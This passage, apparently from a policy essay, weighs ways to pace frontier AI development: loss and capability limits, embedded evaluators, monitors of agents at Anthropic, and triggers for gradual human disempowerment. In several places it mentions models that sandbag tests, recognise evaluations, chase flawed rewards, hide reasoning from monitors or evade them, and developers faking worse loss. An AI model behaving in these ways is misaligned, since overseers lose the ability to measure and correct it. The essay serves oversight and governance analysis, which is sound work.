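A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

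A loss limit might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, examined 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, capping loss would at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to closed models.

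Developers could also make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. Suppose a developer moves 10% of the probability that a model gives each correct token to random other tokens. This adds −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105 to the loss, so a model at 0.70 would appear to be at 0.805. It would look less advanced than GPT-6.2 Astra, which is at 0.761, but would keep all its knowledge. Kaplan mentions subtler methods, such as changing how pretraining ends. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the deception would barely reduce revenue. To lower a score on practical tasks, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage of the measure would be easy, but thinks most plausible alternatives are easier to manipulate.

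The last drawback is that a cap on pretraining could push developers towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on. A badly designed task can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what people want, and Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to flawed environments.

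Kaplan supports this with automated audits of four recent Claude models, in which a lower score means better behaviour. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the base models became larger and stronger. This evidence is preliminary, as Kaplan accepts, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise a test. The audits also compared base models of different sizes, whereas the concern is about adding reinforcement learning to a small one. Better pretraining has its own risk, because a stronger base model may be able to hide more of its reasoning. Kaplan replies that the models monitoring it would improve too. Until someone measures both dangers under the same conditions, it is unclear which would grow more under a cap.

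A limit on loss per token is also hard to apply across companies, because their models split text differently. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, and a limit at 0.70 would stop only the second model. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this.

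A fair comparison also needs a shared test text, but OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own data. Testers normally worry that a company might train on the test to improve its result. Under a cap, a company would instead have an incentive to score worse, and it could do so by keeping text similar to the test out of its training data. The test would have to cover material that every developer needs in its training data.

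### Measures taken after training

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures that cover later training and use:

| Measure | When it is available | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in one training run | Before training | Algorithms improve |
| Pretraining loss | Before reinforcement learning | Later training adds capability, or the developer makes the loss look worse |
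| Capability index | After training | The model under-performs on tests |
| Tests of evading monitors | After training | The model recognises the test |
| AI's contribution to AI research | Once staff have used the model | Estimates vary widely |

Combining measures catches models that a single measure would miss. With a loss limit of 0.89 and a capability limit of 145, GPT-4.5 would cross the loss limit and o3 the capability limit. But using more measures produces more false alarms. If three measures each independently missed 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones, stopping every model flagged by at least one measure would miss about 3% of the dangerous models but stop about 27% of the safe ones. Real measures would make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller.

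One weakness of a capability index as the basis for a speed limit is that its units may not be equal in size. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the ECI with IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval. A rise from 127 to 137 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 139 to 149. A fixed limit only requires knowing whether one model is more capable than another, but a rule that halves the pace requires equal units, and nobody has shown that any index provides them.

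The waiting period avoids this problem because it is measured in days, although someone still has to decide which models it covers. Measures of research and oversight would also show more directly whether safety work was keeping up. Lorica argues that how much AI contributes to building new models and how well people can monitor them deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

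### Checking compliance

A pace limit has to cover unreleased models. In August, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. By November, an internal model had reached 0.225. An inspector who tested only released models would have measured the company's progress too late.

Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in AI companies, modeled on the supervisors who work inside some banks. These evaluators could measure an unreleased model's loss themselves and check whether staff were observing a waiting period. They may not be able to publish what they find. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, for example, though METR could tell readers whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

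A limit may be enforceable even if evaluators keep the evidence confidential. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change its behaviour without publishing its confidential accounts. An evaluator from a nonprofit has no such authority, and rivals who cannot see the evidence have to trust the evaluator's judgement before they agree to slow down. Amodei's proposed law includes a power to block training, which would give that judgement legal force.

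### If a rival does not slow down

A developer that slows down alone can gain only as much extra time as the length of its lead. Suppose it is six months ahead and halves its pace while its rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after twelve months. The developer would have made the same progress in six months at full speed, so it has gained six months for safety work. If it stops completely, the rival catches up after six months, and the gain is the same.

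Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay would therefore use up almost half of a company's three-month lead. If all US developers slowed down together, they could gain six months to a year before China caught up. At best, that would reach the low end of the year or two that Amodei wants.

The calculation assumes that rivals keep their pace, but some learn from the leader's products and might slow down if the leader does. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which could lengthen the lead. Better protection against theft also helps preserve the lead, since someone who steals a model can close the gap immediately.

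Developers would still be tempted to cheat on a shared limit. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, people cooperated well when they knew the exact threshold for catastrophe. Pachocki's window is a guess about where new capabilities will appear, so a developer could reasonably doubt that crossing it first would do much harm. Without a known threshold, keeping developers within the limit would probably require penalties or legal force.

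### Objections to pacing itself

Some critics think pacing is too weak. Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If they don't, extra months might not bring developers closer to an answer. Manheim would stop all training until there are agreed rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying among the leaders so that rivals copy its safety practices, because the strategy also encourages those rivals to race.

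Amodei continues to reject a halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Delay could also harm patients. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If it does, slowing all AI research by a year could lead to many preventable deaths. That is a good reason to exempt uses such as drug discovery from a slowdown, since developers can continue them with existing models, but it does not show that developers need to build stronger general-purpose models as fast as possible.

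Stein-Perlman's objection is harder to answer. A waiting period ends after a set number of days even if no one has learned anything, whereas Pachocki's milestone requires evidence of progress before development continues. The two rules could work together. Evaluators would test a model during the waiting period, and the developer could use it only if the milestone had been met.

### What is agreed so far

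Developers have agreed on more openness, but not on a common speed:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to them |
| Shared safety standards | AI companies have agreed in a White House accord to develop them |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research | Anthropic alone, as an experiment |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Anthropic alone, for its next model |
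| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed by Amodei |
| Common limits based on loss | Proposed by Pachocki, with no agreed number or milestone |
| Combined measures | Proposed by Kaplan |
| Coordination with China | An incident-reporting hotline, but no limit on development |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes the field can agree on common limits and sees discussing perplexity as a way to advance the accord's goals, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan has already helped that discussion by leading both companies to publish loss figures they used to keep secret. Google has not yet published its own figures.

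## Triggers for a slow loss of control

Employers and governments can keep handing work to existing models. An if-then rule for gradual disempowerment would therefore have to measure something other than a model's abilities, and someone other than the model's developer would often have to respond. Bank regulators and flood planners already attach triggers to gradual change.

### A sliding requirement for banks

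When credit grows much faster than the economy, banks tend to make loans that borrowers cannot repay in a downturn, although no single loan causes a crisis. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. Under this rule, regulators make banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money during a boom, then relax the requirement in a crisis so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

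The committee's guide starts with total credit to households and businesses as a percentage of GDP. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between that figure and its long-run trend:

Buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

The buffer is zero for gaps of up to 2 points and stays at 2.5% for gaps above 10. It is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. If credit is 158% of GDP and the trend is 152%, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets then needs an extra $2.5 billion of capital. Banks usually get up to a year to meet an increase, but a cut takes effect immediately.

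Because the requirement changes gradually with the gap, nobody gains much by disputing a small difference in the data. Raising the gap from 6 to 6.1 would require this bank to hold about $60 million more capital, whereas an AI company that just reaches an all-or-nothing trigger might have to stop work.

The trend is the weak part of the formula because statisticians have to estimate it from past data, and later data can change the estimate considerably. Federal Reserve economists Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found in 2011 that revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself. In the example above, raising the trend by 2 points would halve the buffer.

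Regulators have used the guide loosely. The Bank of England had a 1% buffer in place by late 2018, although British credit was well below its trend and the formula gave zero. It could therefore cut the buffer when the pandemic arrived in March 2020. The Federal Reserve had kept its buffer at zero during the preceding expansion, so it had nothing to release. The Bank of England and several other regulators now aim to keep a buffer in normal times too, so they depend less on recognising a boom early.

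A gap from trend is also poor at detecting very slow change. If credit rose by half a percentage point of GDP every year for 50 years, the trend would rise with it and the gap would stay near zero, even though credit had grown by 25 points. The same would happen with a steady decline in human influence, so regulators should compare human influence with a fixed level instead of its trend.

### Flood defences with decision points

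Flood planners have a method called adaptive pathways for dealing with change that lasts decades. They list the measures they could take, work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough, and choose the next measure early enough to build it before those conditions arrive.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, does this for London. The Thames Barrier has protected the city from tidal floods since the early 1980s and should continue to provide its present standard of protection until about 2070. Choosing, designing and building whatever follows could take 30 years, so the government needs to decide by about 2040. It could improve the existing barrier or build a new one, and the plan sets land aside to keep both options open.

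The dates in the plan can change. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the flood walls and the number of times the barrier closes. It reviews the indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten. After the first full review, it brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

The indicators still need interpretation. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, about the most its engineers want in a whole year. Only nine of those closures were for high tides. The other 41 kept the tide out while heavy rain drained down the river. Someone who used the total to measure sea level might have called for a new barrier immediately.

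Planning for AI would be harder in one respect than planning for sea-level rise, which does not make the Environment Agency worse at measuring it. Growing dependence on AI may remove the journalists and experienced officials who would otherwise notice a problem, so the trigger has to come while those people can still carry out the response.

### Indicators of human influence

The table lists some candidate triggers for society as a whole. The levels are only illustrations, since no one has the evidence to set them properly.

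| Area | Indicator | Possible trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Share of national income that people earn by working | Five percentage points below its 2025 level | Give people without savings a share of income from capital |
| State | Share of a government's revenue that comes from one company | 25% | Put the excess into a fund that residents own |
| State | Share of cases that officials can handle with the AI switched off | Below 30% in an unannounced drill | Hire and train staff until the office passes |
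| Culture | Share of people who get most of their news from feeds that AI writes | 50% | Pay for independent local reporting |

In the town from the earlier example, a data centre paid $40 million of the council's $73 million in revenue. Under the second rule, about $22 million of that would go into the fund, leaving $51 million to spend. If the data centre's owner left, the council would lose 36% of its spending money instead of 55%. That would still hurt, but the owner's threats would put less pressure on the council, and the fund would help pay for services while the council looked for other revenue.

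The drill is the most direct measure of whether people could still take back control. A benefits office that settles 1,000 claims a day with AI but only 150 without it would fail, whether its staff had retired, forgotten the rules or never learned them. The drill would make some claimants wait an extra day for a decision. Banks already accept something similar when regulators test how they would cope with a crisis.

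Culture is the hardest area to measure, because whether people get their news from an AI feed or a human-edited newspaper doesn't show how independently they think. Regular surveys like Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations could track how often people let a chatbot make personal decisions for them, but only AI companies have the transcripts.

AI companies have better records of their own work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and the effects of this. Their main concern is the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If agents make 1,000 changes to a company's code each day, and staff carefully review only 400 of the 600 that need it, the gap is 200.

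Automation could narrow or widen this gap. Agents leave detailed logs, which are easier to audit than a person's thoughts, and staff who no longer write routine code have more time to check it. But staff may spend that time building stronger models, or gradually lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. If AI makes more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, the combination is more worrying than either trend alone. Companies could also record how researchers spend their time, which actions AI may take without approval, and how often it tries to undermine research or hide misbehaviour.

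### Anthropic's three measurements

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave outsiders figures of this kind on the share of AI research that AI does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박, 2026), lists the main values. Anthropic did not attach triggers to these figures, so the triggers in the last column are hypothetical.

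| Measurement | Reported value | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AI research that AI leads | 26% in August | At 50%, outsiders test whether staff can explain and reproduce recent results |
| Oversight of agents | A monitor covers all actions and blocks 0.002%; people review about 50 cases a week | If the monitor misses more than 2% of planted violations, the company runs fewer agents until it improves |
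| Computing power for safety | 6% of the power used for AI research, in one week of July | If the share falls below a required minimum, the company moves computing power to safety work |

AI "leads" a task if a person gives general instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the research, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based these categories on a scale from the research group Epoch AI.

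Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. A flood plan can be reviewed every five years, but even an annual review could have missed this entire change. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of data are a weak basis for that forecast, but they show that the share of research led by AI needs checking every month.

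The oversight figures are harder to interpret. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions in August. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 decisions, or at least 21,000 that month. People reviewed 50 cases a week, or about 220 in the month. Even if all of those were blocked actions, people saw only about 1% of the blocks.

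Full coverage means that every action passes through the monitor, but the monitor can still miss harmful ones. The block rate would make a bad trigger because it could fall if agents behaved better or if they got better at evading the monitor. The detection rate is more informative. To measure it, testers could instruct an agent to attempt 1,000 violations, such as sabotaging an experiment, and count how many the monitor caught. Chan and colleagues suggest such experiments, but caution that a test environment may not resemble real work and that the results do not show how often agents would misbehave unprompted.

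A computing power requirement could use a sliding scale, as the bank buffer does. Suppose a company had to devote at least 6% of its research computing power to safety while AI led up to 25% of its research. The minimum would then rise steadily, reaching 13% when AI led 50% and 20% once it led 75%. A company that automated quickly would have to expand its safety work at the same time, and nobody would need to agree on exactly when automation became dangerous.

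Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Total computing power may be verifiable, but the share used for safety depends on what counts as safety work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count, and it also makes the model easier to sell. One week in July may also not have been typical. According to the Korean summary, outsiders would need the definitions of the categories and would have to rerun the classification on a random sample.

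Anthropic plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor these measurements. It also expects the values to change if developers coordinate to slow down, so the measurements could help check whether a company has slowed its research as it claims. If AI's share of the work and the computing power behind it kept rising, the company would need to explain why.

### Baselines and causes

Whether a trigger based on automation has been reached can depend on how automation is defined. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In August it led 26% of the company's research and did none of it fully autonomously. A rule that took effect at "50% automation" of AI research would already apply if it measured the share of code Claude wrote, but would be far from applying if it measured the share of research Claude led or did fully autonomously.

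The share of work done by AI can mislead even when it is well defined. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called it a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. At Anthropic in April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Probably nobody would have done it otherwise. If a team used to do 100 tasks a month and AI adds 300 that people had never had time for, AI's share is 75%, even though the staff still do everything they did before.

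Estimates of the overall speed-up at Anthropic depend on the method and the choice of models. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Regulators could reduce disputes over these estimates by setting the method and the list of models before anyone knows the results.

Causes are harder to specify in advance. In the United States, the share of business income that goes to workers fell by roughly six percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, too early for modern AI to have contributed much. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall was due to foreign competition, older kinds of automation and the growing power of large companies. If the trigger in the first row of the earlier table had used 2000 as its base year, it would have been met before ChatGPT was released.

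Requiring proof that AI was responsible would probably delay the response for years. Even with access to private data inside Anthropic, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's threshold for automated research only requires AI to be a plausible cause, and governments could use the same standard. Some responses also make sense whatever the cause. For example, people who lose their jobs need an income whether the cause was AI or foreign competition.

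### Benefits, gaming and responsibility

People may want the change that sets off a trigger. The office that settles 1,000 claims a day pays sick people sooner than it did when officials settled 400. A rule that forced it to use less AI would make them wait longer, and they would soon complain to the politicians responsible. Bank regulators face a milder version of this problem, because a credit boom also helps families buy houses. They let the lending continue and make banks better able to survive its consequences. The office could similarly keep its AI and pay for enough trained staff to pass the drill.

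Measures against sudden AI risks can worsen gradual ones. IFP, a US think tank, proposes a conditional form of pacing, with thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed a threshold would get incentives to move resources elsewhere, for instance by using computing power and staff to run existing AI and find new uses for it. That might prevent a sudden jump in capability, but it would also speed up AI's spread through the economy, which is how gradual disempowerment happens.

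Companies will also adapt to whatever regulators measure. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects them to split up, rename or relocate systems to stay out of a regulated category, while the harm moves somewhere less visible. To keep AI's share of leadership below 50%, an AI company could break a long task into ten short ones and have an employee approve each step, so that the work counted as collaboration.

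The bank buffer has a partial defence against this. It applies only to banks, so borrowers can turn to other lenders, but its indicator, the credit gap, counts those loans too. An indicator for AI should similarly include work that a company passes to contractors or runs on freely downloadable models, even if the rule covers only large firms.

It is also unclear who should act. The Bank of England sets its buffer and the Environment Agency looks after the Thames plan, but no institution is responsible for human influence as a whole. A labour ministry might track wages, a media regulator might watch the news, and AI companies might count their agents, yet each could report that its own part looked tolerable. Each trigger should therefore name an institution with the power and money to respond.

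Responsibility across borders is easier to arrange. Under the Basel rules, a bank has to meet the buffer of each country it lends in, so a German bank cannot undercut British banks in London by following a lower German rate. A government could likewise apply its triggers to every AI service that people in its country use, wherever the developer is based. A country that acted alone would still face higher costs than its competitors.

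### What researchers propose

Kulveit and colleagues, who set out the gradual disempowerment argument, want to start with measurement, including figures that separate AI's share of the economy from that of human workers. They also discuss requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing income from AI and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. The tax fits the trigger approach best, because its rate could rise automatically as workers' share of income fell, without a new political fight at each step. Delegates are riskier, because they would add to the reliance on AI that they are meant to protect people from. The researchers also call for work on how to keep whole societies, and not only individual AI systems, serving human interests. This cannot be tied to a trigger yet because no one knows how to do it.

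Jedlička objects that the main gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, jumps or meets a public backlash, triggers designed for a steady loss of control may activate at the wrong time. Indicators would still be useful, but regulators would have to check them after any large change as well as on fixed dates.

Paz argues that finer risk categories and better data will not be enough, because each new rule changes the behaviour it was meant to control. Regulators should instead map who makes which decisions and what incentives they have, simulate how companies might respond to a rule, and keep revising it after it takes effect. For the 50% trigger, even a simple simulation in which companies choose how to divide their tasks would probably expose the loophole before the rule became law.

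Paz's argument makes it easy to overlook that a company or ministry can use constant revision to loosen a trigger just before reaching it, as Anthropic did with its security standard in May 2025. One solution is to let regulators tighten a trigger at any time but loosen it only at a scheduled review, on the advice of people who do not have to comply with it. Paz also points out that some developments become impossible to reverse, so the timing of a rule matters as much as its content.

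Commercial secrecy limits what the public can check. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. A total could trigger a rule that applied to every developer, but regulators would also need the individual figures to identify which developer's oversight had weakened.

Agencies can start measuring before anyone agrees on the triggers. A benefits office that runs its first drill in 2030 will be unable to learn how many claims its staff could have handled in 2026.

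## Choosing a design when the risk profile is uncertain

Early measurements help most when harm develops slowly enough for someone to act on them. Governments that must now choose rules for AI often cannot tell whether harm will develop that slowly.

### The argument for matching

The case for matching governance to the type of risk has four steps:

1. A gradual risk leaves time to correct mistakes, and a sudden one does not.
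2. If there is time to correct mistakes, monitoring and adjusting is cheaper. If there isn't, a limit set in advance is safer.
3. The wrong approach is costly, because it leads either to needless restrictions or to a response that comes too late.
4. Governments should therefore monitor and adjust for gradual risks, and set limits in advance for sudden ones.

The first step is nearly true by definition, and experience supports the second. England can review London's flood defences every five years because the sea rises slowly, but nobody could manage a plutonium core that way. But the argument depends on the unstated premise that governments know which type of risk they face before they choose a design.

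Well-informed people disagree about whether AI's risks will be gradual or sudden. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a common view in AI safety that AI will soon automate most AI research, quickly surpass the best humans at almost every mental task, and then transform the world far faster than electricity did. Each claim is about both direction and speed, so two people can agree that AI will eventually do most work yet disagree about whether regulators have three years to prepare or thirty. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the view that change will be slower, but only until some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement.

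Research may not show in time whether the risk is gradual or sudden. Ecologists have studied shallow lakes for decades, and a manager may still be unable to tell whether a lake can recover. Researchers studying AI have no past example of a society adopting systems this capable.

### A worked example

Suppose a government has to choose between monitoring a risk and setting a limit in advance. The costs below are illustrative, and include both the harm and the burden of the rules:

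| | Change is gradual | Change is sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and adjust | 5 | 100 |
| Preset limit | 15 | 20 |

If *p* is the chance of a sudden change, the expected costs are:

Monitoring = 5 × (1 − *p*) + 100 × *p* = 5 + 95*p*

Preset limit = 15 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 15 + 5*p*

The limit and monitoring have the same expected loss when *p*, the probability of sudden change, is 10/90, or about 11%. Above that, the limit is better even if gradual change is much more likely, because an unnecessary limit adds only 10 to the loss compared with monitoring, while lacking a necessary one adds 80.

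The result depends heavily on how bad a sudden change would be without a limit, which is also the hardest cost to estimate:

| Cost of a sudden change under monitoring | The limit is better if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|
| 30 | 50% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |

The limits someone can justify this way depend on how bad they think the worst case is, ranging from very few if they expect society to recover quickly to almost any if they think the worst case is human extinction.

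The example also shows what better information is worth. At a 20% chance of sudden change, monitoring costs 24 on average and the limit costs 16. A perfect forecast would let the government choose correctly every time and lower the average cost from 16 to 8, so it would be worth up to 8. A forecast that was right 80% of the time for each kind of change would lower the cost to 12.8. Following a forecast no better than a coin toss would raise the cost to 20, so the government should ignore such a forecast. Most of the early-warning indicators that O'Brien and colleagues tested on lakes did about as well as a coin toss.

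### Fees and fixed quantities

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman analysed a related choice. A government that wants less pollution can charge a fee for each tonne and let companies decide how much to emit, or it can set the total quantity itself. With perfect information, both policies give the same result. Weitzman asked which policy does less damage if the government misjudges the cost of cleaning up.

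Suppose a regulator wants a factory to remove 100 tonnes of a pollutant, because it expects the last tonne to cost $100 to remove and prevent $100 of harm. Each tonne costs $2 more than the one before. If every tonne then turns out to cost $20 more than expected, the factory still removes 100 tonnes under a fixed quantity, but only 90 under a fee of $100 a tonne.

If each extra tonne prevents $0.50 less harm than the one before, the best amount is now 92 tonnes. The fee comes close to that amount and wastes $5, while the fixed quantity wastes $80. If each extra tonne instead prevents $8 less harm, the best amount is 98 tonnes, and the fee wastes $320 while the fixed quantity wastes $20.

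Weitzman's formula for the general case, with straight-line costs and benefits, is:

Advantage of a fee = σ² × (*c* − *b*) ÷ (2*c*²)

Here *c* is how steeply the cost of each extra tonne rises, *b* is how steeply its benefit falls, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs (400 in the example, since the error is $20 either way). A fee is better than a fixed quantity if *c* is larger than *b*, and worse if *c* is smaller.

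Near a dangerous threshold, a small change in quantity makes a large difference to the harm, so *b* is large and a fixed quantity is better. For a gradual harm, *b* is usually small. One year's CO2 emissions, for example, barely change the total in the atmosphere, and economists who applied the formula to climate change found that a carbon price would bring several times the expected net benefits of fixed annual quantities. A government can still keep to a carbon budget by adjusting the price over the decades.

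Weitzman's result supports the matching argument, but both rest on the unstated assumption that the regulator knows how steeply the benefits fall. The regulator in the example is wrong about costs but knows this slope, whereas AI regulators may not know whether *b* is $0.50 or $8.

*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the rule to governments that regulate separately while pollution crosses their borders. Each government should still compare its own *b* and *c*, as long as the governments' uncertainties are independent. That condition probably fails for AI, because developers use similar methods, so a surprise in one country is likely to occur soon in others.

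### Combining monitoring with central control

A government that doesn't know whether AI risk will be gradual or sudden could prepare for both. Kasirzadeh would combine distributed monitoring and central control in a tiered framework. The central tier would include international monitoring, strict development protocols and a coordinated emergency response.

In the cost example, suppose a combined approach costs 8 if change is gradual and 25 if it is sudden. In the gradual case it costs more than monitoring alone, because someone has to prepare the limit, and in the sudden case it costs slightly more than a limit already in force. The combined approach has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of sudden change is between about 4% and 58%, so a government could choose well even if it were very unsure of the risk.

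Kasirzadeh also wants to close the gaps between existing frameworks, which treat social, catastrophic and existential risks separately. For example, a labour regulator might notice that power companies have replaced most of their control-room staff with AI, while an AI agency notices that a new model is good at attacking power grids. Neither finding would look like an emergency by itself, but together they might be one. Kasirzadeh does not explain who would combine these findings or what they could order companies to do.

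The combined approach is also less attractive if its two parts interfere with each other. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think they do.

### Resilience instead of restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that controlling a superintelligence would require concentrating power over AI. They worry more about people using AI for terrorism, repression or exploitation, which they would defend against by spreading power and capable AI widely. A compromise between concentrating and spreading power could therefore fail to protect against either superintelligence or misuse.

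They also reject calculations like the one above. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes and no exact model for calculating their odds. Estimates of the risk often differ by a factor of ten or more.

This is a strong objection to using any single number. The break-even method requires judging only whether the chance is above or below a threshold, but that threshold moves from 50% to 0.1% as one cost changes. Still, a government cannot avoid the choice by declining to estimate the chance, because setting no limit means acting as though the chance is below the threshold.

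Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is to prefer policies that help whichever view of AI is correct. They emphasise resilience, the capacity to deal with harm, and sort the measures into four groups:

- **Protecting society in general**, for example by supporting a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the capacity to respond**, through research, transparency rules and technical expertise in government.
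- **Specific defences** that are useful in any case, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Spreading AI more widely**, through competition, openly downloadable models and several regulators instead of one.

They accept that the last group could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend it anyway, cautiously, with readiness to change course.

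They oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning limits on how many people can obtain powerful AI. Such limits make everyone depend on a single barrier, which can fail if someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds that nuclear controls were enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They argue that if restrictions can delay the spread of powerful AI by only months, governments should concentrate on using that time to strengthen defences.

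The essay's main example is software that finds security flaws automatically. For years, anyone has been able to download such programs, which search on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited most, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. The essay acknowledges that the early internet was much less secure, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites.

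The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 support part of this argument, because replacements were already available. But the companies are also withholding their methods, so restricting information and strengthening defences can work together.

Resilience is least convincing as a strategy for a disaster that would destroy the ability to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. But the astronomers could measure the asteroid's path and had seven years to do it, while AI researchers have no comparable measurement and don't know how long they have.

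The disagreement with Kasirzadeh has narrowed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect rapid progress in capabilities to continue and take recursive self-improvement seriously. They want resilience to become central, alongside alignment and other defences, and agree that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

### Precaution

Under the precautionary principle, a decision-maker should not choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm, even if its expected benefits are large. The principle suits irreversible harm, because later policy changes cannot undo it. It does not require an exact probability, although someone still has to decide what counts as significant.

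Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, notes that the answer can depend on how many decisions one considers together. Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each new AI system adds 0.1%. Each system is allowed on its own, but 100 of them together carry about a 9.5% chance. The principle does not settle whether the government should judge each system or the whole series, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians who have been short-sighted about climate change will choose the whole series.

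An industry-wide cap on total risk would settle the scope in advance, but it would be as hard to measure and divide as any other budget for AI. Precaution can also be used to argue both for and against the same policy. For example, a licensing system that leaves two companies in control of all powerful AI might itself carry a significant chance of very serious harm.

Vredenburgh was responding to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade people to ban dangerous AI. When harm accumulates, accidents may give no warning. Over decades of deregulation, for example, banks held ever smaller cash reserves, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortfalls did not lead to stricter rules. The system looked sound until reserves were too low everywhere. Since the 2008 financial crisis, central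 banks have relied more on stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe shock before one occurs.

Another problem with waiting for an accident is that the accident would have to be bad enough to change people's minds but not bad enough to be the catastrophe itself. A regulator who deliberately allowed an accident in order to win support for a ban would also be using the victims as a means to an end.

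### How experts rank the risks

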